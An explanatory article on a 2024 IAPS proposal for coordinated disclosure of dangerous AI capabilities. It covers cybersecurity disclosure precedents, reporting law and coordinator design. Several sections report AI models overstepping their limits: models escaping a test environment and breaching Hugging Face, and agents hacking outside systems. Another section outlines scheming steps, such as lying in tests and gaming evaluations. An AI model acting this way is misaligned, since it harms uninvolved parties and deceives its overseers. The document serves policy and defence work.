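# Coordinated disclosure of dual-use AI capabilities: the 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

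## The 2024 report and the cybersecurity practice it borrows from

Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities (CDDC) is a proposed procedure for reporting that an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Whoever discovers the capability reports it privately to a central office. That office sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to agencies and companies that can prepare defences, before the capability becomes public knowledge or reaches people who would misuse it.

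Six researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the proposal in June 2024: Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon, Bill Anderson-Samways, Oscar Delaney and Zoe Williams. They posted their report, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), on the preprint server arXiv in July and revised it in October. On 26 June, the Federation of American Scientists published *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (2024), a shorter memo for Congress by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee. AI companies were already testing their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, but the three wrote that it was unclear what should happen once a test found one. They saw no immediate concern in the models of mid-2024 and wanted a small system in place early, as a "fire alarm".

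### How a software flaw goes from private report to publication

The authors based their procedure loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the cybersecurity practice of reporting a software flaw privately so that the software's makers can fix it before it becomes public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* explains that flaws are kept secret because knowledge of them can give attackers an advantage until the people running the software have a remedy.

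A flaw in Wi-Fi encryption illustrates the steps. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, found that an attacker within range of a Wi-Fi network could read traffic that users thought was safely encrypted. The flaw, known as KRACK, was in WPA2, the protocol that secured all modern protected Wi-Fi networks. CERT-EU's *KRACK* (2017) pointed out that the flaw was in the standard itself. It therefore affected products from every manufacturer, and no single company could fix it.

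Vanhoef began telling manufacturers about the problem in mid-July. He had planned to publish in August, ADTmag (2017) reported, but delayed and began working with industry organisations once he saw how widespread it was. CERT/CC then became the coordinator and, according to the vendor list in CERT/CC (2017), notified companies such as Aruba Networks and Asus on 28 August. Manufacturers wrote their fixes under an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until a set date. Johannes_Dennin (2017), in *KRACK attack on WPA2*, copied an advance notice to a network company's user forum. It gave that date as 16 October, when CERT/CC and KU Leuven would publish together. They published on that date, three months after Vanhoef's first private report.

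The process had problems. Asus dated its security advisory 18 October, two days after the flaw became public. Vanhoef had notified the developers of the OpenBSD operating system on 15 July, before CERT/CC became involved, and they quietly released a patch during the embargo. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, had objected to the proposed deadline, according to a Q&A by Vanhoef that a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier's *New KRACK Attack Against Wi-Fi Encryption* (2017). An early patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, so one participant who releases early can shorten the time the embargo gives everyone else.

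CERT/CC distinguishes five roles in this process. The IAPS authors work with three, and the correspondence is roughly this:

| Role in CVD | In the KRACK case | Counterpart in CDDC |
|---|---|---|
| Finder and reporter | Vanhoef | **Finder**: an AI developer, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester |
| Coordinator | CERT/CC | **Coordinator**: an office, preferably in the US government, that receives, sorts and passes on reports |
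| Vendor, who makes the product | Makers of Wi-Fi equipment and software | **Defender**: the AI developer, which can restrict or withdraw the model |
| Deployer, who installs the fix | Network operators and device owners | **Defender**: government agencies, and companies such as those that synthesise DNA |

An AI developer can therefore be both the finder of a capability and a defender against it. The coordinator also has a larger role than in the Wi-Fi case, where Vanhoef told manufacturers first and CERT/CC sent its notices about six weeks later. Under CDDC, a finder tells both the coordinator and the developer from the start. The report argues that a finder in CVD has to keep asking "who else should I tell?", and that a single point of contact gives a clearer answer. The end of the process is less like CVD, because a dangerous capability may have no patch to wait for.

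*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) also adapts the practice to AI, proposing a version for algorithmic flaws with an independent panel to adjudicate. The IAPS report cites this work and describes its subject as unintended model behaviour. The report itself covers dual-use capabilities, which are different because a model that finds security holes for an attacker may be working exactly as its developer intended.

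### What counts as a dual-use capability

"Dual-use" had no settled meaning in AI when the authors wrote, and it has conflicting ones elsewhere. In some US regulations it refers to goods with both commercial and military uses; other writers apply it to any technology that can do both good and harm. The authors took their working definition from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order covers strong performance at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health and safety, and gives three examples:

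- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- permitting a model to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model with dangerous capabilities meets the definition in the Federal Register (2023) even if its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests.

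Many of the experts the authors interviewed complained independently that definitions of this kind are too vague, and the authors call this one of the more robust points of consensus they found. If a definition is vague, a company afraid of being penalised for silence may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while a company unsure whether the law protects a given report may send nothing.

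The authors suggest adding persuasion and manipulation to the list of capabilities, along with a model's ability to plan over long periods or to copy itself and spread. They also want future definitions to cover defensive uses. The hard part is deciding how much help to a novice counts as "substantially" lowering a barrier, and they leave that threshold to future work on evaluation and risk modelling. This is a serious gap, because the whole procedure starts with someone recognising a dual-use capability.

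### Interviews, gaps and recommendations

The authors drew up a first list of gaps and remedies from desk research, then put it to experts. They held a workshop with seven people on the gaps affecting finders, then switched to individual interviews to reach more of the busy people in government and industry. In all, they consulted 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, outside evaluators and universities. They revised the design as interviewees criticised it, and they say the final gaps and recommendations differ substantially from the early ones.

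Interviews are a good way to learn where the procedure would get stuck, because some of the interviewees came from the kinds of organisation that would have to file the reports or act on them. The interviews can't show that the procedure would work. The authors don't explain how they chose their interviewees, and they attribute views to "many" or "several" experts without giving counts. Taking part did not imply endorsement. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* includes two invented scenarios, one about cyberattacks and one about pathogen design, but no trial run.

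In their research, the authors found four gaps in the arrangements of 2024. They call the first the *evaluation gap*. Interviewees doubted that existing tests capture the risks that worry them, and a test built for one company's model may not transfer easily to another's. There was also no agreement on which capabilities are dangerous. The authors say they do not try to close this gap and instead assume that evaluation techniques exist and will improve. Much of the proposal depends on that assumption, because a capability that no test detects will not be reported.

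The *reporting gap* arises when findings exist but never reach the government, because finders fear leaks or legal trouble, or don't know whom to tell. The *coordination gap* is that no US government office has the task and the staff to collect such findings and pass them on. The *defence gap* is that no agency is clearly responsible for responding to some threats. Biological and cyber risks have agencies with the right expertise, but a model that deceives its operators or acts on its own fits less neatly into any existing agency's remit.

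Seven recommendations follow, four for the US government and three for developers of the most advanced models.

| No. | Who should act | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Congress | Assign a government coordinator for capability reports, and strengthen the duty to report |
| 2 | The president or Congress | Name lead agencies for working groups of defenders, one for each type of risk |
| 3 | Congress | Fund the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body (renamed CAISI in 2025), to build up official capacity for model evaluations |
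| 4 | The standards agency NIST, or a non-governmental body | Lead the development of a common language for reporting and triage |
| 5 | Developers | Set clear policies and intake procedures for independent researchers who report capabilities |
| 6 | Developers | Keep response plans ready, and build working relationships with defenders |
| 7 | Developers | Work with the working groups to identify capabilities that could help defenders |

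The first recommendation, a coordinator that the authors thought would cost about $8 million a year, is the most important. Without it, finders have no central place to send reports, and the working groups have no steady supply of them. Developers could adopt the fifth and sixth recommendations on their own, and the authors urge them to draw up response plans voluntarily if no law requires it.

### The federal rules underneath the proposal

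Before the 2024 proposal, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 already obliged some companies to report to the government. Section 4.2(a) directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting requirements within 90 days on developers of potential dual-use foundation models (large general-purpose models with capabilities of the kind defined above). Developers had to describe their training activities and how they protected them, state who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they guarded those, and provide the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. Until NIST issued guidance, the red-team results had to cover any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

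The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute whose core powers of compulsion, according to the legal publication Lawfare, "were designed for steel mills and tank factories". The duty relied on a different part of the act, section 705, which lets the president gather information from industry. IAPS doubted that section 705 would survive a legal challenge as the basis for the duty. It noted that past governments had used the section only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and that a complex reporting duty with no end date could prove "legally problematic". IAPS also thought that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that received the reports, was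 not equipped to share them across government on the scale CDDC might need.

Lawyers and advocates disagreed about using the act to oversee AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) listed it among the particularly promising existing powers, but also held that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, called the use of the act for AI reporting an abuse of emergency powers.

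On 11 September 2024, BIS published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) to make AI safety reporting permanent. It had already sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January. To fit regular reports into this statute, BIS had to justify them as a study of the defence industrial base, and much of its reasoning concerns whether military manufacturers could obtain AI models and rely on them. The last reason it gives is the need to prepare for hostile use of dangerous capabilities.

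Under the draft, companies would notify BIS each quarter of training runs above 10^26 operations, including any planned for the next six months, and answer its questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year.

This would have been slow as an early warning system. A developer that found a dangerous capability on 16 April could have waited until its next notification on 15 July and then taken 30 days to answer questions, so the government might have learned of it four months late. CDDC starts when a developer discovers such a capability, but the draft did not require companies to report discoveries as they made them. The draft implemented an order that predated the proposal, and BIS did not cite the proposal in it. IAPS submitted a comment suggesting ways to give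 outside evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies a larger role.

BIS had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order as one of 78 measures he cancelled that day.

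The revocation removed the instruction to use the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power on AI developers, seven months after the IAPS authors had built their proposal around it. It did not change the act or the older order that delegated that power to the Commerce Department. Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned in their memo that the next administration might overturn the reporting duty or that a court might strike it down, and had asked Congress to put one into law.

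Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, makes cooperation voluntary. It invites companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

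## Reporting a capability: who reports, what, when and with what protection

IAPS expects most early reports to come from the five to ten companies that build the most advanced models. A company's own testers are usually the first to see a new capability, and under CDDC the company would report it directly to the coordinator. In the paper's hypothetical cyber scenario, a developer reports a capability partway through a training run, when a test shows that the unfinished model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own.

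Some outside testers work for the developer under contract, as METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done for OpenAI and Anthropic. Under CDDC's general rule, a finder tells the developer and the coordinator at the same time. In its pathogen scenario, however, academic researchers testing a biological design tool before release go to the company first. If the law requires the company to report, it passes the finding on. If there is no such law and the company does not report the finding, the researchers can take it to the coordinator themselves through a whistleblower channel.

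The reporting channel would need its own staff, because AI specialists don't normally answer the hotlines the US government already runs, such as those at the cybersecurity agency CISA. The proposal calls for a unit whose staff know what to look for and when to escalate. This unit is also the closest the design comes to a remedy for disputes. According to the proposal, if a hired evaluator thinks a finding is serious and the company disagrees, there is no clear way to settle the disagreement.

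The proposal includes no separate reporting route for government testers, such as the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, so the general rule would apply to them. Independent researchers without a contract mostly test models after release. The fifth recommendation is that developers open an intake desk for these researchers' capability reports, modelled on the policies software companies publish for reports of security flaws.

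The desk could share a web page and a form with a company's existing security channel, because a researcher who gets around a model's safeguards and reaches a dangerous capability has found both a flaw and a capability. The company would need staff who can tell the two kinds of finding apart and alert the right team. The proposal also recommends that companies publish rough thresholds for what is worth reporting and say how quickly they respond, since a researcher who expects no useful answer may simply post the finding online. It acknowledges that having more outsiders test a model makes it more likely that someone will find a dangerous capability, but also increases the number of people who could reveal it.

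### What goes into a report and what stays out

A capability report, in the authors' tentative list, should contain:

- the developer's name and address, or the evaluator's if someone else did the testing;
- an identifier for the model, ideally in a standard format;
- a marking that shows how sensitive the information is;
- all dual-use evaluations from training and the period before deployment, with their results, the scale of the testing and who took part;
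- current and planned safeguards, including up-to-date incident response plans;
- the computing power behind the model: how much, for how long, on which chips and where.

Reports would exclude model architecture, training datasets, and training and fine-tuning techniques, because these are commercially sensitive and a thief could use them to build a competing system. The proposal also calls for penalties for missing or inaccurate reports and some means of checking reports, but it specifies neither.

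Only a developer could complete this form. An outside researcher who gets usable help with a pathogen from a public chatbot knows the model's name and the result of one test, but not which chips the developer used or what is in the developer's response plan. The proposal leaves the format to a later standard-setting process, which would have to produce a shorter version for outsiders.

Kraprayoon and colleagues would limit the legal duty to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Executive Order 14110, and would let some authority change it. The threshold might have to fall to 10^25 if better algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from less computing. It might also have to fall if outsiders draw dangerous behaviour out of released models by building "scaffolding", software that helps a model carry out harder tasks. It could rise to 10^27 if society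 adapts, or if models at the threshold turn out not to be dangerous enough. Unlike the executive order, the memo sets no lower threshold for biological models, so the design tool in the pathogen scenario could easily fall outside the duty.

### Why finders keep quiet

Most of the obstacles the authors found are legal or commercial, and they propose a remedy for each.

| Why a finder might keep quiet | Proposed remedy |
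|---|---|
| A company fears that officials will leak its trade secrets | Exempt trade secrets from public-records requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and keep training methods out of reports |
| A company fears that regulators will use the report against it | Liability protection modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 |
| The finding involves classified information, or checking it would be a crime | Legal clarity, which the coordinator would work out with the White House, agencies and Congress |
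| Employees and hired evaluators have signed non-disclosure agreements | Protection from retaliation, and a publicised route to the government |
| A finder doesn't know what the government will do with the information | A sharing agreement that limits its use |

The proposal's weakest remedy is the one for the legal risks of testing. If a model works out secret nuclear weapons information, the researcher who prompted it might face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act. Checking a result can be illegal too, because one way to confirm that a model has designed a controlled substance is to make the substance. The protections that the proposal describes in detail mainly guard companies' trade secrets and reputations, and would not obviously help a researcher who faces prosecution.

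Kraprayoon and colleagues prefer a legal duty to report, with voluntary reports alongside it. A duty would cover companies that would rather stay silent, though it may also lead them to report too much. Voluntary reporting needs no new law, but a company can stop whenever a report would embarrass it. To make voluntary reporting more reliable, they suggest Information Sharing and Access Agreements, contracts that the Department of Homeland Security already uses. The finder would promise accurate and complete reports, and the government would promise to keep them secure, use them only for agreed purposes and follow a set procedure if someone broke the terms. They also suggest that an agreement could rule out using the reports in antitrust cases.

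Companies' conduct in 2026 supports the case for a duty to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Companies have even less reason to report quickly when a capability has not yet harmed anyone, as it had in both of these cases.

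### How early to report

IAPS lists the lack of reporting deadlines among the problems of 2024 and asks Congress to set some. It cites two American cybersecurity rules as models. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and another rule gives federal agencies one hour. IAPS doesn't propose a specific deadline for AI. One difficulty is deciding when the clock starts, because evidence for a capability may build up over weeks of tests.

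Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, would start reporting much earlier. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue that developers should report "precursory capabilities", skills without which a dangerous capability would be impossible. They compare these to the skills of a burglar, who must be able to hold tools before learning to pick locks, and must pick locks before emptying a vault.

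The proposal illustrates step-by-step reporting with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The model can first reason about itself, then reason that people oversee it and that its goals differ from theirs, then lie about its abilities during tests, and finally game its evaluations without anyone noticing. A developer would report each step to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests revealed it, before deployment. The institute would guard the information more closely as the model approached the danger threshold.

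Pistillo and Stix cite the IAPS report for the idea of a central clearinghouse and for its call for standard criteria on what to report and when. But IAPS wanted to limit reports to a small set of serious findings. Current models already have the first capabilities on the scheming list, so a duty to report every precursor would produce many reports that call for no action. Precursor reports would, however, catch the small gains that several experts interviewed by IAPS worried could add up unnoticed while everyone waited for a dramatic jump. A workable rule might require reports only at the later steps, for instance when a model can hide its abilities from testers. Developers and governments would first have to agree on the steps, and Pistillo and Stix offer theirs only as an example.

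### What the law requires

Governments could instead collect only incident reports, which describe actual events and so require less agreement about hypothetical dangers. Kraprayoon and colleagues see value in incident reports, but argue that only capability reports can help prevent the most serious incidents, because those are made before the harm occurs. Legislators have since relied mainly on incident reports.

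| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must a developer report a capability alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police | No, but large developers send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
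| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, with the same exception |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office | See next row |
| EU AI Act | A model reaches "high-impact capabilities" | Two weeks | European Commission | Yes, but only in general terms |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | "Serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | AI Office | In part: signatories also submit a justification of the model's risks |

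California's SB 53 has a narrow trigger for reporting. In Counsel Stack's text of the law, a critical safety incident includes tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed. The wording of this last case is from the law's parallel definition for whistleblowers, as given by FindLaw. It comes closest to a capability report, but it applies only after the model has deceived its developer.

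Suppose a test shows that a developer's new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. No incident has occurred, so the 15-day reporting deadline doesn't apply. The state might learn of the finding from the developer's next summary of internal risks, normally due every three months. The public might not learn of it until deployment, when large developers must disclose the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025).

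The legislature had wider aims than this. Its findings, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), describe reporting as a way for the government to respond if threatening capabilities emerge. The law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, a protection that IAPS had sought at the federal level. Both resemble the IAPS proposal for CDDC, but no documented link connects the law to that proposal.

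SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. According to ZwillGen, it bars developers from preventing covered employees from disclosing dangers to public health or safety. But Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A hired evaluator, or an engineer who discovers a dangerous capability while doing other work, may have no protection under this section. New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

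Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law. The act's 72-hour reporting deadline matches the cybersecurity rule that IAPS had cited, but again there is no documented evidence that IAPS influenced it.

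The EU comes closest to requiring a capability report. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The deadline can fall before release and before any harm. But the notice mainly serves to place the model in a more strictly regulated class, and it might not mention that the model can help with a pathogen. Pistillo and Stix consider two weeks too slow.

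### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when the models broke out of the test environment. According to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and stole data. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish without human direction. O'Brien was also the lead author of the CDDC proposal.

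According to Covino and colleagues, the attack took place on 11 July and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and had already said publicly that it suspected an AI agent.

California officials said the breach fell below their mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI did notify the EU. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate, though they doubt that the EU AI Act clearly required a report. The breach caused no death or injury and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding.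 Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not cover similar ones in future.

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. These changes would have brought the Hugging Face breach within California's rules, but would not have required OpenAI to report anything before the attack.

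Under CDDC, OpenAI would have had to report once its tests showed that the models could find and exploit unknown flaws unaided. A report could have given officials and likely targets some warning if earlier tests had revealed the ability. If the evidence first appeared in the test that led to the breach, a report would have come too late for Hugging Face, although other companies could still have used it to prepare for similar models. The memo's argument that capability reports come before the harm therefore depends on testing being safe.

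### Models that companies use only internally

IAPS has since proposed a reporting standard that fills some of these gaps. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sets out a single report that a developer could use under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code of practice. Oscar Delaney and Joe O'Brien, both from the 2024 team, co-wrote it. The paper cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic's staff could use for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

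A developer would first ask whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, for instance because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If so, the developer would check whether its existing safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) still holds. The case would have to cover what the model or a malicious employee could do, whether either is inclined to cause harm, and whether either would have the chance. If the risk on any of these counts had risen, the developer would send the regulator an update within 14 days. Otherwise it would report every three months.

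This gives CDDC the deadline it lacked, at least for internal models. A jump in capability would start the 14-day period even if nothing had gone wrong. But the 14-day deadline is a recommendation that goes beyond what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. The reports would also go to separate regulators in California, New York and Brussels, whereas CDDC would have sent them to one coordinator.

Regulators would still depend heavily on what a company chose to tell them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that outsiders without access to internal models can struggle to confirm that a report is accurate. It cites one recent exception, in which METR compared the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI after all four let it examine their strongest internal models.

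## Receiving and sorting the reports: the coordinator

Under the IAPS proposal, every capability report goes to one office, the coordinator. Its main tasks are to build relationships with finders and defenders, run secure and legally protected channels for reports, sort what arrives, and pass serious reports to the agencies that can act on them. Much of the sorting is basic checking. If an evaluator labels a biology result as a cyber finding, the report could go to the wrong agency, so the office needs staff who can catch the mistake.

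Some reports, such as one about a model that can copy itself to other computers, will have no obvious recipient. Under the proposal, the coordinator would track such risks and organise the defence against them until it found someone better placed to take over. This would be a demanding job for an office that mainly passes on information.

The authors look for four qualities in a coordinator:

- **Expertise:** staff understand AI evaluations and the threats well enough to judge a result.
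- **Connections:** companies, agencies and other defenders trust the office.
- **Impartiality:** its funding and staffing keep it independent of any one party.
- **Security:** it can protect extremely sensitive information from theft.

The coordinator's connections make it harder to be impartial, because it would get most of its reports from five to ten companies and have good reason to keep them happy. Security matters more than usual because the coordinator would hold a list of the most dangerous things that current models can do. To limit the damage from a leak, the authors want the coordinator to collect only what it needs for sorting. Some details, such as testers' names, would go no further than the coordinator or the lead agency.

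### One place to report, many places to respond

The proposal centralises reporting to make it easier for finders. A company, for instance, would deal with one office and one set of requirements. That office could also write a standard form and improve it as reports came in. The federal government already runs similar clearinghouses, including the National Response Center, which takes reports of oil and chemical spills, and FinCEN, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

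Responding to a report takes specialized knowledge, and people who can protect a power grid can rarely screen DNA orders as well. The coordinator would therefore pass each report to a working group under an agency with the right expertise. The government already protects critical infrastructure this way, with the Department of Energy responsible for the energy sector. A company could still call a contact at the health department directly, since the coordinator is meant to provide a minimum level of information-sharing, not to limit it.

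### Four possible homes

The full IAPS report finds no obvious home for the coordinator and does not choose one. It makes a case for four existing offices, including the US AI Safety Institute, and mentions the possibility of a new office. But in their memo to Congress, Kraprayoon and colleagues, three of the report's six authors, choose an office within the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

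| Candidate | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, Commerce Department | Already received reports under Executive Order 14110; knows AI hardware from its work on export controls | Lacked the staff and the mandate to share reports widely; companies may be wary of a regulator |
| US AI Safety Institute, Commerce Department | Expertise in AI safety; part of NIST, which is not a regulator; leads a consortium of companies and civil society groups | Concerns about NIST's funding |
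| CISA, Department of Homeland Security | Already shares cyber threat information with agencies and companies; can hold working group meetings in private | AI specialists don't normally staff its hotlines |
| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, Energy Department | Access to classified test facilities in the national laboratories, and links to the nuclear security agency | Much smaller than the others |

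The memo recommended BIS mainly because companies already reported to it. That reason disappeared when President Trump revoked the order. Since then the Safety Institute has looked like the stronger candidate, because it has the expertise and companies have less to fear from it. But it can't compel anyone to report, so Congress would still have to make reporting mandatory.

If the government did not set up a coordinator, a non-governmental body could do the job. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. Such a body might not need a new law or an executive order, and it could probably hire faster. But if it passed information between AI companies, it might need protection from antitrust lawsuits. The authors prefer a government office because the reports bear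 on national security and need very strong protection.

In 2024 a bipartisan Senate roadmap raised the idea of an industry information-sharing centre for AI. The institute's proposal objected that an office receiving reports on every kind of AI risk might be too overloaded to act quickly on the dangerous ones.

### What $8 million would buy

The authors estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff at $400,000 each, or $6 million a year. Another $1.5 million would pay for technology, $300,000 for outreach and $200,000 for training, for a total of $8 million. They adapted these figures from CISA's budget for managing software vulnerabilities. The coordinator would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year.

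That range is wide, and the authors give only a rough basis for it: five to ten companies that test for several capabilities about once a quarter, plus whistleblowers and independent researchers. A simple calculation, which is not the authors' own, helps narrow it. They propose working groups for six risk areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and model autonomy. If each company tested one model in all six areas every quarter and filed one report per test, five companies would send 120 reports a year (5 × 6 × 4), and ten companies would send 240.

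The budget comes to $80,000 per report if the office receives 100 reports a year, and $8,000 if it receives 1,000. With 1,000 reports, each staff member would handle about 67 a year, or more than one a week. That is manageable for routine results but tight for a report that requires several calls to the evaluator and a search for the right agency.

Company tests alone would account for only the lower part of the range, so a total near 1,000 would mean many reports came from outsiders. The authors expect independent researchers to send more low-credibility reports, though some would still be important. To speed up sorting, they suggest giving companies, established evaluators and known experts an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. The coordinator would then get to a serious finding from an unknown researcher only after those reports.

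### Sorting by decision instead of by score

The fourth recommendation is for NIST to lead work on a common language for reports and triage, with help from developers and security researchers. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), MITRE or Carnegie Mellon could lead it instead. The proposed model for this language is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a scheme from Carnegie Mellon that CISA uses to decide how urgently to deal with software flaws.

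Under SSVC, an analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, such as how much control it gives an attacker, whether attacks can be automated, and how badly it could affect the public. The answers are categories, not numbers. In CISA's version, each combination of answers leads to one of four decisions:

- **Track:** take no special action for now, and fix the flaw in the normal course of updates.
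- **Track\*:** do the same, but watch closely for changes.
- **Attend:** involve supervisors, and fix the flaw sooner than usual.
- **Act:** involve the organisation's leaders, and fix the flaw as soon as possible.

The authors prefer this to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives each flaw a severity score out of ten. They object that the scores are subjective, focus too narrowly on technical severity, and may not reflect how widespread a flaw is. An official also can't tell from a score of 8.1 how soon to call the developer.

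An invented report shows how a version for AI capabilities might work. A hired evaluator tests a model six weeks before its release. Six of ten volunteers with no laboratory training use the model to complete a harmless exercise that stands in for a difficult step in growing a pathogen, compared with one in ten using only a search engine. The coordinator confirms that the finding is biological and grades it. Potential harm is high. Ease of use is also high, because the volunteers needed only ordinary chat. Access is low, because only the company and its testers can use the model.

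A reasonable decision would be Attend, because officials and the developer have six weeks to strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. If the model were already public, the decision would be Act. If only two of the ten volunteers had succeeded, it might be Track\*, because a difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The authors warn that one reader might take a grade of "high" to mean about 10 expected deaths and another 1,000 or more. If experts expected misuse of this model to cause 300 deaths, the first reader would grade the harm as high and choose Attend. The second would grade it as medium and might choose only Track\*, even though the authors want the president notified of threats of hundreds of deaths. They therefore want the standard to specify at least the rough order of magnitude for each grade.

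SSVC is also less useful for capabilities than for flaws. One factor in CISA's version is whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, which is often the best evidence of urgency. A capability report comes before any harm, so the coordinator would rarely have such evidence. The authors accept that the coordinator's staff would have to rely on judgement while the science of evaluation is immature.

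### What the government has built since

No federal arrangement made public by late 2026 is clearly set up to receive capability reports. The government has instead improved its own access to models and begun collecting incident reports.

The US AI Safety Institute still exists under a new name. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. Its work includes evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super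 intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

This testing matches part of the third recommendation. The proposal called for Congress to fund the institute so that officials would not depend on companies' own statements and could draw on classified knowledge of weapons when they tested models. It also considered placing government auditors inside companies, but suggested that another agency might have to do that because NIST is not a regulator. Testing makes the institute a finder, and it would become a coordinator only if it also took in other people's findings and passed them on.

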